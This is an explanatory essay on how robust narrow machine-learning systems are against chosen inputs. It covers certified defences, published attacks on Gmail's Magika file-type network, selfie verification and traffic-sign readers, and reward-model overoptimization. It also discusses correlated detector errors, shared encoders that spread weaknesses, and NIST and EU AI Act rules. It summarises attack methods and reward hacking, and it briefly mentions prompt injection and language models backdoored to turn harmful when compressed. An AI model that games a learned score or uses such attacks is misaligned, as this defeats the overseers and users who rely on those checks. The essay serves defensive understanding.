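A distance of 1.16 is small for a large photograph. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 image, alters each value by about three quarters of a step on the scale from 0 to 255. The standard leaderboard test for these photographs lets an attacker change every value by up to 4 steps, which allows a total distance of about 6.1. The certificate therefore does not cover many of the attacks in that test.

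Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image to find a lower bound on *p* with 99.9 per cent confidence. More recent work, such as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), uses 10,000 copies at the same confidence level. Each certificate therefore has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, and an operator who issues a million of them should allow for up to about 1,000 false ones.

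Sampling also limits the certified distance. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label, *p* could be as low as 0.9993, by the same reasoning as the 3/*n* bound. The certified distance can therefore be at most about 3.2σ, or 1.6 when σ is 0.5.

When the vote is close, the smoothed classifier abstains. In one of the 2019 experiments, with 100 copies per image, it abstained on 12 per cent of ordinary photographs. An attacker can also force it to abstain with a change slightly shorter than *R*, because the certificate guarantees which label would win the full vote but not a wide margin.

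Developers can certify a network's answer with certainty, without sampling, by building the network so that its scores cannot change faster than its input. Suppose moving an image by a distance *r* changes each score by at most *r*, and the top score leads the next by *m*. An attacker who moves the image by *r* can reduce that lead by at most 2*r*, so the answer cannot change within a distance of *m*/2. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built such networks with one to two billion adjustable values for the ImageNet photographs.

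### How accurate are certified classifiers?

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and with a certificate that no change up to a stated limit will alter the label. It is a lower bound on the classifier's true robust accuracy, while the classifier's accuracy under attack is an upper bound (*LiST*, 2026).

The first three rows of the table come from Ladner and colleagues and cover networks trained specifically to make such proofs easier. The last three cover one smoothed classifier from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025).

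| Images | Largest change | Method | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps per colour value | Bounds and splitting | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps per colour value | Bounds and splitting | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 step per colour value | Bounds and splitting | 41.2% | 27.8% |
| ImageNet | Distance of 0.5 | Smoothing | 79% | 74% |
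| ImageNet | Distance of 1.0 | Smoothing | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet | Distance of 1.5 | Smoothing | 79% | 56% |

In the first row, the verification program ran out of time on 6.6 per cent of the test images, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent. For smoothing, certified accuracy falls to 0 at a distance of 2, because the noise level and the number of samples limit the largest distance that can be certified.

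Certification greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered photographs. With the same limit of 8 steps, the best adversarially trained classifier for CIFAR-10 gets 93.6 per cent right without an attack and 75.3 per cent right under known attacks. The certified network in the second row gets only 57.2 per cent right without an attack, but it provably withstands every attack within the limit on about a third of the photographs.

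Certified accuracy is also an average over test images. The proofs cover only inputs close to those images, so the share of new photographs that would receive a certificate is an estimate, like any other test result.

### What certificates leave out

A certificate covers only the inputs in its stated set. For image classifiers, the set usually consists of slightly changed versions of one picture. One group of problems in the 2026 competition involved camera movement, a more realistic danger for a robot, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Proofs about the ACAS Xu networks cover wider ranges of inputs, but only for the properties someone thought to check. They also cover only the networks' advice, and Katz and colleagues left it to later work to prove that an aircraft following that advice would avoid a collision.

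Some properties cannot be checked because nobody can write them down. A rule such as "never advise 'clear of conflict' when an aircraft is directly ahead" translates into ranges of numbers, but no one has a formula for which images show a cat. Proofs about image classifiers instead start from a photograph that a person has labelled and require the classifier to give the same label to nearly identical images. They leave out images of cats that do not closely resemble a labelled photograph.

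Researchers can describe a larger set of images with a second network that generates them. One group of competition problems involved a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The organisers connected it to an image generator with four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. Several programs settled all 60 checks and found only one violation. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce within the chosen input ranges, but a real camera may record images outside that set.

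A proof may also fail to hold for the code that runs. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in their program, so they could not fully guarantee its proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe the same problem with counterexamples very close to the limit, which may count as violations in one version of the software but not in another. The organisers chose one fixed version to settle such cases.

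Verification programs have bugs too. The organisers knew the answers to one set of problems in advance, and they rejected 14 of one simple program's answers. Errors are harder to catch when nobody knows the answer. On the two vision transformers, a program called ACT reported that all 200 properties held, while the winner could prove only 123. ACT may have found a better method for these networks, but it proved far fewer properties than the winner on another set of image classifiers. The rules counted ACT's 200 answers as correct because nobody produced a counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

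In an 18-year project, Schaeffer and colleagues faced similar risks, including programming errors and data corrupted during transmission. They checked all their results for consistency, and others independently confirmed some of the calculations.

### A narrow task and a small input space

All these systems have narrow tasks, so narrowness cannot explain why complete checks work for only some of them. Checkers and Go are both board games with exact rules, but Go has more than 10¹⁴⁹ times as many positions. Telling a 3 from a 7 is in some ways narrower than advising an aircraft, since it has two answers instead of five, but a digit image has 784 inputs, and there is no exact rule for which images show a 7.

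A complete check is feasible when the input space is small, or has few enough dimensions for a proof to cover large regions at once. The 2026 competition included 12 control networks with two to six inputs, where the property had to hold for every state within fixed limits. The best programs determined whether the property held for each of the 12 networks, and it did for six. Even with so few inputs, the developers needed an exact property and a network simple enough to analyse.

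Developers can sometimes make the input space smaller. The ACAS Xu networks are easier to check because engineers had already reduced each encounter to seven quantities. A developer could also replace a camera image with a few measurements, such as the distance and speed of the nearest object. But another part of the system must extract those measurements from the image, and that part still accepts every image the camera can produce. If an attacker makes that part report the wrong distance, even a fully verified network will give advice suited to the reported distance rather than the real one.

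## Which narrow systems in use face inputs chosen against them?

Most of the attacks described so far took place in laboratories. How much they matter in practice depends largely on who supplies a system's inputs and what those people want.

### The same task with different suppliers

Spammers, fraudsters and malware authors write the inputs to the filters that are meant to stop them, and they profit when a filter makes a mistake. A car's camera records whatever is beside the road, so anyone could put up a sign to confuse the car, though hardly anyone does. A weather model takes readings from instruments whose owners want an accurate forecast, and a factory that photographs its own parts wants to find the defects.

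The operators of the weather model and the factory can learn most of what they need to know from a test on a fair sample. The inputs can still drift from the intended distribution, for example when someone replaces an instrument, but nobody is choosing them to cause errors.

Whether a narrow system faces inputs chosen against it depends on who gains from its errors, not on its task. If a factory camera starts inspecting parts from an outside supplier, the supplier gains whenever a bad part passes. If people can bet on the temperature at one weather station, somebody gains by warming its thermometer. When such an incentive appears, the model and its test results stay the same, but the results no longer predict how often the model will be wrong.

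### Face recognition

Some services let people prove who they are by photographing an identity document and taking a selfie. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security tested 16 commercial systems for this task with 1,632 volunteers. A false match occurs when a system accepts one person's selfie with another person's document. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that, on the median system, false matches were 11 times as common when the two people were demographically similar. Ten systems met all the department's minimum standards, but only seven had an acceptable rate of false matches for similar pairs.

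A thief with several stolen documents can pick the one whose owner looks most like the thief. This requires no computation, but it makes the error rate for random pairs of faces a poor guide to the thief's chances. The best systems still do well. Shufti, a vendor, says its system made 50 false matches in 250,000 attempts with similar pairs, or 0.02 per cent.

An impostor can also hold a photograph or a mask up to the camera. Twelve systems tried to detect this without asking the user to do anything, and only one kept its error rate on attacks within the department's limit, at 1.7 per cent (Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*). Of six systems that did require the user to do something, one let no attacks through but rejected about 6 per cent of genuine users. The attacks were staged, so the results show how vulnerable the systems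 are, not how often fraudsters succeed.

### Malware in email

Gmail checks attachments in stages because running its most advanced scanners on every file would be slow and expensive. A quick check looks for obvious signs of malware. A small neural network called Magika then helps identify the file's type so that Gmail can send it to a scanner for that type. Magika has a very narrow task and does it well on ordinary files.

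In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tried to get malware past scanners by fooling Magika, which identifies file types. If Magika gets a file's type wrong, the file may go to a scanner that isn't designed to detect what is wrong with it. The researchers, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, made Magika misidentify 90 per cent of files in seven common formats by changing only 13 bytes, and the altered files still worked. With Gmail's permission, they also sent a malicious document between two of their own accounts, and Gmail delivered it.

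Changes to malware, unlike changes to an image, need no size limit, because the attacker can alter any number of bytes as long as the file still does harm.

Google had published the same version of Magika that Gmail used, so an attacker could compute its gradients directly. Nasr and colleagues tried retraining the network from a different random start and keeping the new version secret. For attacks that changed ten bytes, this cut the success rate from 90 to 35 per cent, but an attacker who trained several substitute networks could regain most of the lost success. They then developed a stronger defence, which Google has deployed. Even an attacker with large resources who changed 50 bytes succeeded against it only 20 per cent of the time. Nasr and colleagues wanted to make Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system, and they don't claim to have solved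 the problem.

### Altered road signs

Since 2017, researchers have used printed stickers and posters to fool neural networks that read traffic signs. Some hide a real sign from the network, and others make it detect a sign that is not there. Six research groups had demonstrated these physical attacks by 2024, but only two had tried them on a commercial car, and each used a single model.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four popular car models against reproductions of the three sign-hiding attacks that seemed most likely to work. They computed each attack's pattern on two publicly available networks and tried the patterns on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They drove past each of the 30 resulting combinations of attack, network, sign and car three times. In 28 combinations, the car recognised the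 sign every time. In the other two, both involving the same car model, the attack hid a stop sign on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers, which mostly tested research networks.

One reason may be that three of the four cars keep signs in memory. After detecting a sign for one second, they still had it in memory a minute after the researchers had hidden it, and cleared it only once they had driven past its position. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are ten such moments, and the attack has an independent 90 per cent chance of working at each, the probability that it hides the sign throughout is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a false sign, because that attack has to work only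 once. With an independent 10 per cent chance at each of ten moments, it succeeds about 65 per cent of the time.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the only car without it also resisted every attack, and the car that missed the stop signs had it. The manufacturers' networks may differ too much from the ones used to compute the patterns.

These results are reassuring about a random attack on a random car, but less so for owners of the vulnerable model, since their cars presumably run software similar to the tested car's. Wang, Xie and colleagues also drove only at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, and did not test false signs on the commercial cars.

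### Do real attackers compute gradients?

None of these attacks was the work of a criminal. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that actual attackers use simple tactics, which is why security teams have not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. In slides for a 2023 conference, Apruzzese and colleagues reported searching the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and finding no incident that came from adversarial examples or gradients.

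Their explanation is that attackers pick whichever working method takes the least money and effort, and skilled people can often find one without any calculations. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. A detector is also usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques. A spammer has to get past all of them and cannot easily learn from each attempt, because the filter does not respond immediately.

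Others have made similar arguments. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposed real-world attacks and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who else would want to. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to programs that detect intrusions into computer networks. Outsiders cannot normally see such a program's gradients or query it, but they can make simple changes to network traffic without doing either.

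Gradient attacks do seem to be rare in practice, as the sceptics say, but the strong claim about testing still fails, because simple tricks also produce inputs that the designers did not expect. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves provide good evidence of this. They obtained about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that had left a security company's detector uncertain. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Many of the others they examined used tricks known for decades. The designers would have learned little about any of these by testing the detector on a fair sample of the pages they expected.

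The phishing sample is weaker evidence about whether real attackers compute gradients. It contains only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would exclude a highly effective adversarial page, which the detector would confidently classify as safe. Apruzzese and colleagues return to this question at the end of their slides and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

The easiest way to attack a system can also change. Disguising malware by hand takes a lot of work, and Nasr and colleagues argue that attacking Magika was easier, partly because Google had published it. If defenders block the simple tricks, gradient attacks may become the easiest option left.

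### Adversarial inputs without an enemy

A system can face inputs that exploit its errors even when nobody wants it to fail. Suppose one program produces many candidates, and another scores them and keeps the best. If the scoring program greatly overrates a few rare candidates, it will tend to keep them.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A program gives one of three answers to a question: a good one 49 per cent of the time, a mediocre one 49 per cent of the time and a bad one 2 per cent of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed scoring program gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The scores look useful on ordinary answers because they rank the two common ones correctly. The table shows the average result when the program generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

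| Answers generated | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

A little searching helps because it avoids the mediocre answer. But with 100 tries, the bad answer appears at least once 87 per cent of the time, and the scoring program picks it whenever it appears.

### Optimization against a learned score

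Chatbot developers face this problem when they train on people's preferences. They ask people which of two answers is better and train a reward model to predict these judgements. A reward model is a narrow system that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this optimization continues. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimized a language model against them. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

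They used two methods of optimization. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, as in the table above. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. To measure how far each method had moved the answers from the original ones, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* sampling it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the gain in the gold score closely follows

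*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling, and

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-*n* sampling, α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1).

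With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-*n* sampling peaks at 1 when *d* = 2, or about 147 answers. It falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training data raised the gold score. A penalty for moving too far from the original language model had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that model.

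Simple random errors in the scores would not explain the fall. If each score were the true quality plus independent noise, and both followed bell curves with equal variance, choosing higher scores would still improve quality, although only half of the apparent gain would be real. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise takes some other form or something else is going wrong. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that if huge errors are more common than equally large differences in true quality, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and further optimization can do harm.

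Searching for answers with an imperfect score does not always make the results worse, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that adding the same constant to every score makes all of them wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the answers that the search can find.

### What later experiments added

Some newer methods train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods well, so the problem persists without a separate reward model.

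Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much more data would help. In an idealised model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve, they proved that the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(ln *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* is the KL divergence. Searching harder increases *K*, which helps only until *K* reaches about ln *M*. Beyond that point the developers need more comparisons, and the number grows very quickly. To double the largest possible gain, they would have to raise *M* to about its fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

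They checked this with a gold model of 70 billion adjustable values, smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the training labels contained no noise, the formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best gold scores. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the exact formula is uncertain. With either formula, each further improvement takes far more data than the last.

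Developers can also collect new judgements on the optimized answers and retrain the reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of such failures, this slows the decline, but the benefit shrinks with each round.

### When AI services feed one another

In Drexler's picture of AI services, many narrow systems perform tasks for clients, and some clients would presumably be other AI systems. Whether an input from a friendly program is safe depends on what that program is searching for.

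Suppose the factory that inspects its own parts adds a design program that tries thousands of shapes and keeps the one that the inspection program rates highest. If the inspection program mistakenly rates a bad shape highest, the design program will keep that shape, even though nobody in the factory wants a bad part to pass.

An ordinary test helps little here. If the inspection program makes no serious error on 10,000 random shapes, the 3/*n* bound means its rate of serious errors could still be 0.03 per cent. A design program that draws 10,000 new shapes from the same source would then have a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one that causes such an error. If the inspection program rates that shape above all the sound ones, the factory will build it. A design program that improves its shapes step by step can also produce shapes entirely outside the tested distribution.

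The factory may not notice, because the ratings keep improving. To detect the problem, its engineers need a measure of quality that the design program is not optimizing, such as building and testing a few of the winning parts. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares choosing among candidates with a learned checker and choosing by executing them. With the checker, true quality peaked at about 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048. With execution, quality kept improving and reached 0.83. However, a factory can't build thousands of parts to choose one, and people often use a learned score because real tests are expensive.

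Errors can also pass from one service to the next. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, observe that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are part of larger systems. How those systems are arranged can make attacks harder or easier. A spammer on Facebook has to get past every layer, so each layer adds some protection. In Gmail, one mistake by Magika could send a file to the wrong scanner, and the quality of the right scanner would then make no difference.

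Developers who test a scoring program by itself cannot tell how many candidates it can safely rank, because that also depends on how the client's program searches, which the client can change at any time.

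## What is still gained by keeping a system narrow?

Attacks on classifiers and Go programs show that testing does not bound a narrow system's worst case. But defenders of narrow systems have other arguments, and the best one does not depend on testing.

### Limited outputs limit the harm

If a system can give only a few answers, the harm from a single answer cannot exceed the harm from the most damaging one given at the worst possible moment. This limit holds for every input, including adversarial ones. KataGo can only place a stone or pass, so the cyclic attack can only make it lose a game.

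How much the bound helps depends on what the output is used for. The ACAS Xu networks can give only five pieces of advice, but a wrong "clear of conflict" can cause a collision. A face recognition service that compares a selfie with an identity document may give only two answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US standards agency NIST, describes a man who got fake driving licences past one such service, ID.me. According to federal prosecutors, he used wigs as part of a 2.5-million-dollar unemployment fraud.

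Operators can often use ordinary code to lower the limit on what an attacker can gain. For example, a program might look at photographs of damaged goods and decide whether to refund the customer. If the code caps each refund at £50 and sends any request after the twentieth in a day to a person, an attacker who fools the program every time gets at most £1,000 a day from it. An altered photograph cannot defeat the cap, because the code that enforces it does not take the photograph as input.

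Developers can restrict what goes into a narrow system too. A photo sorter does not need internet access or a memory of earlier uploads. Drexler lists several such limits, including ones on a system's information, memory and size, and points out that they can work even if nobody understands how the network represents knowledge. A service can also limit the number of queries per customer. This slows down an attacker who searches by trial and error, but does little against one who prepares the attack on a substitute model. In a few cases, such as the aircraft networks, there are so few inputs that developers can prove properties for whole ranges of input values.

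### Recognising and repairing failures

Many narrow tasks have definite right answers, so failures are fairly easy to recognise. For example, anyone can see when a program has lost a game of Go. If the software does not change and the operator keeps a log of its inputs, engineers can replay a failure exactly and check whether a repair works.

Wrong answers to open-ended questions are harder to recognise, so developers of language models often use another language model to judge the answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested such judges on multiple-choice questions with known answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake itself.

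This advantage of narrow systems has limits. When a filter lets a prohibited picture through, the operator learns of the failure only if someone complains. Fixing one failure may also leave similar ones in place, as KataGo's developer found when new ring attacks beat the retrained program.

### Why a general system usually has a wider worst case

For any one system, adding inputs to the set *S* cannot lower the worst-case risk, because the maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. A general-purpose assistant accepts almost any text, and often pictures and files. If it can also send emails or run code, its worst output is more harmful than a wrong label.

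The NIST report reflects this difference in its index of attacks, which separates predictive systems, such as classifiers, from generative ones, such as chatbots. Both can suffer from corrupted training data and leaks of private information. Only the generative list includes prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the developer's instructions, and attacks that compromise other resources connected to the model. The attacker's text can be in a web page that the model reads for someone else.

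None of this proves that a particular general system is worse than a particular narrow one. The general system may do much better on the inputs both accept, and a developer can give it a narrow interface. A general model that can only return one of ten labels has the same limit on its outputs as a classifier trained from scratch on those labels.

An instruction to stay on one subject gives much weaker protection. Suppose a company tells a chatbot to discuss only its products. On average the chatbot will behave like a narrow system, but it can still produce any text that a general one can. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, there are prompts that will trigger it. Such prompts still exist after training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it.

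### Building from separate parts

Drexler expected developers to build large systems from distinct components, such as one for vision and another for planning movements. They could test each component by itself, test the whole, and reuse components with a good record in new products.

Testing components separately helps engineers find the source of an error, and fixed connections between components limit what each one can affect. But a component's good record depends on the inputs it has received. A vision component that worked well in warehouses may not work on roads. Even a faultless planner doesn't help if an attacker has made the component that feeds it produce wrong outputs. Reusing a component also spreads any hidden weakness to every product that contains it.

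### Three detectors and one attack

Drexler also wanted systems to check one another, with several proposing solutions to a problem while others looked for flaws. He argues that adding more untrustworthy components to such an arrangement can make the whole safer. He says explicitly that these checks depend on the systems being independent, and much of his discussion is about how to stop them from colluding. But systems that share a weakness can fail together without colluding.

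Suppose a website checks every upload with three programs that detect deepfakes (realistic fake pictures of people) and blocks the upload if any of them flags it. Each program misses 1 per cent of ordinary deepfakes. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same deepfake with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Now suppose an attacker alters a deepfake until it fools the first detector, and that pictures altered this way fool each of the other two 60 per cent of the time, independently. The probability of passing all three is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent, 360,000 times the rate for ordinary deepfakes. The last column of the table assumes that each detector also wrongly blocks 1 per cent of genuine pictures, again independently.

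| Detectors | Ordinary deepfakes that pass them all | Altered deepfakes that pass them all | Genuine pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100% | 1% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 60% | 2% |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 36% | 3% |
| 10 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1% | 10% |

The extra detectors still help, because one detector alone would have let every altered picture through. But the attacker needs only about three tries on average to get past all three, assuming the second and third detectors fail independently. That assumption also matters under attack. The attacker gets past all three 60 per cent of the time if exactly the same pictures fool the second and third detectors, and 20 per cent of the time if the two sets of pictures overlap as little as possible.

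An operator should therefore measure how often attacks carry over from one detector to another. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) gives a grid of these success rates for every pair in a collection of detectors. The assumed rate of 60 per cent is not especially pessimistic. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, computed attacks on several detectors at once and tried them on one that had been left out. When each colour value could change by up to 32 steps out of 255, three attack methods succeeded 89 to 90 per cent of the time on average. That limit is four times the usual 8 steps, so someone might notice the changes.

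### How different do the checkers have to be?

Attacks are harder to transfer between models with different designs. When Nasr and colleagues attacked Gmail's file-type network, they succeeded much less often if the target's design differed from their substitute model's. Even an attacker with several substitutes of varied designs could not be sure of success against a defender with plenty of computing power.

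Combining different kinds of input, such as a picture and its caption, is a less reliable safeguard than it seems. According to the NIST report, an attack on just one of the inputs can be enough to fool the system. Researchers have also found efficient ways to attack both at once.

Training data is another source of shared errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how to train several accurate models from one data set so that they rarely all fail on the same input. When a model fails because of random choices during training, such as its starting values, retraining with new random choices may produce a model that gets the input right. But if the data set contains no examples of a rare kind of input, every model trained on it lacks the same information. For a kind that makes up one input in 10,000, the probability that a random data set of 10,000 examples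 contains none is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. With 50,000 examples it is 0.7 per cent.

Separate data sets solve this problem for ordinary errors. If a training run has a 10 per cent chance of producing a model that fails on a given input, the chance that three models trained on independent samples all fail on it is 0.1 per cent. This takes three times as much data, and Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold prove that some increase is unavoidable in the worst case. Separate data sets would not necessarily stop an attacker, since Szegedy and colleagues' adversarial digits transferred between networks that shared no training images.

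Buying models from different companies may not make their errors independent either. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 language models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. The mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies.

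*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. This is a fair criticism of the comparison with random guessing, because unrelated models may all choose the same wrong answer if it is especially plausible. But the reason for the agreement hardly matters to an operator who relies on models to check each other. Two checkers that make the same mistake provide no protection against it, and the operator can measure directly how often this happens.

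### Narrow products built on shared general models

One criticism of Drexler's picture is that companies no longer train a separate model for each service. They often adapt one large general model to many tasks, which is much cheaper. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) describes this as standard practice in computer vision, where products for classifying images, judging distances and searching for pictures may all contain the same public model.

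An attacker can download that model too. It usually serves as an encoder, which turns each input into a list of numbers that a smaller, task-specific part then interprets. If an altered picture produces the wrong numbers, every product that relies on them may fail, whatever its task. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) considers an attacker who has the encoder but knows nothing about the products built on it. The attacker tries to steer those products towards a chosen answer, even after developers have trained the encoder further for their own tasks. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) studies the same danger for models that interpret recordings of brain activity, with an attacker who never queries the private system. It calls the weakness "a shared upstream security risk" because one public encoder can support many separate products.

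The criticism weakens the case for narrow systems mainly on the input side. A product that can return only ten labels can still do only limited harm, whatever encoder it contains. But its developers cannot assume that an attacker needs to study their particular product, or that a competitor's product would catch what theirs misses.

Products that share an encoder can share its weaknesses, but sharing can also help defenders. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) aims to make one encoder resistant to attack so that many products benefit without retraining each one. If this works well, a single repair could protect a whole group of products.

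Buyers still need to test the finished product. The NIST report warns that organisations may be unable to inspect a model's values for hidden flaws the way they can inspect open-source code. Developers often compress a general model by storing its values less precisely, to make it cheaper to run. Researchers have shown that someone can prepare a language model that seems harmless at full precision but becomes harmful when a customer compresses it with a widely used method.

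### What guidance and law ask for

The NIST report is voluntary guidance. It recommends that researchers test defences against strong adaptive attacks and try to break their own. It also recommends measuring accuracy and robustness together, since a defence can improve one while reducing the other. According to the report, testing against attacks is useful because it can close off many routes and make an attack require more resources than most attackers will commit. But most defences have no mathematical guarantee, so organisations that use models in high-stakes settings may need other safeguards as well. The report does not recommend how much risk to accept, since that depends on the use.

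The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its rules on robustness cover only systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components of products such as medical devices, and some systems used in education, employment and law enforcement. A program that plays Go or sorts pet photographs is outside these rules because the classification depends on what a system is for, not on how narrow it is.

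*Article 15*, as set out on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and providers to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. "Where appropriate", this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. The article does not specify which attacks to test, how much an attack may change an input, or a pass mark, and does not explicitly require providers to publish accuracy under attack.

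Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that Article 15 of the Act treats accidental errors as a matter of robustness and deliberate attacks as a matter of cybersecurity. If one of a company's programs happens to exploit another's errors, the robustness rule presumably applies. The article's duties apply to whole systems, not just the models inside them. Nolte et al. also criticise the article for leaving important terms undefined. Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail.

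Delays to those standards are one reason the rules do not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their area of use, such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product safety law. Systems already on the market by those dates will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment did not postpone the separate duties for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

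### What a sound test report would say

A useful test report separates what the testers sampled, what they attacked and what they proved. For a website's filter against prohibited pictures, it might read as follows (all the figures are invented):

> These results apply to version 4.2 of the filter, in the compressed form that the website runs, which contains a publicly available image encoder. Testers drew 30,000 pictures at random from uploads between March and August 2026, two people labelled each one, and the filter made no errors. For uploads from the same distribution, its error rate is below 0.01 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but only 600 of the pictures were prohibited, so it could still miss up to 0.5 per cent of prohibited pictures. Testers then altered those 600 pictures to get them past the filter, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. With full access,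 an attack designed for this filter got 228 through, using 100 iterations from each of ten starting points. With only 1,000 queries per picture, testers got 54 through. Three engineers also spent 20 days each making prohibited pictures by any method they liked, and 11 passed. Attackers with more time or better methods may succeed more often. For 150 of the 600 pictures, a verification program proved that no change of up to 1 step per colour value alters the answer, but there is no proof for other pictures or larger changes. The filter can only publish or block a picture, and a prohibited picture that it publishes stays online until a moderator removes it.

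Both error bounds come from the 3/*n* rule, but the looser one matters more to an operator who wants to keep prohibited pictures out. The attack figures are only minimums. Only the proof covers every input in a stated set, and that set is small.

The developers should repeat the attack tests when someone publishes a better attack on the encoder, even if the filter has not changed. Without the section on attacks, a seller could truthfully advertise this filter as more than 99.99 per cent accurate on ordinary uploads, and a buyer would not learn that 38 per cent of the altered pictures got through.
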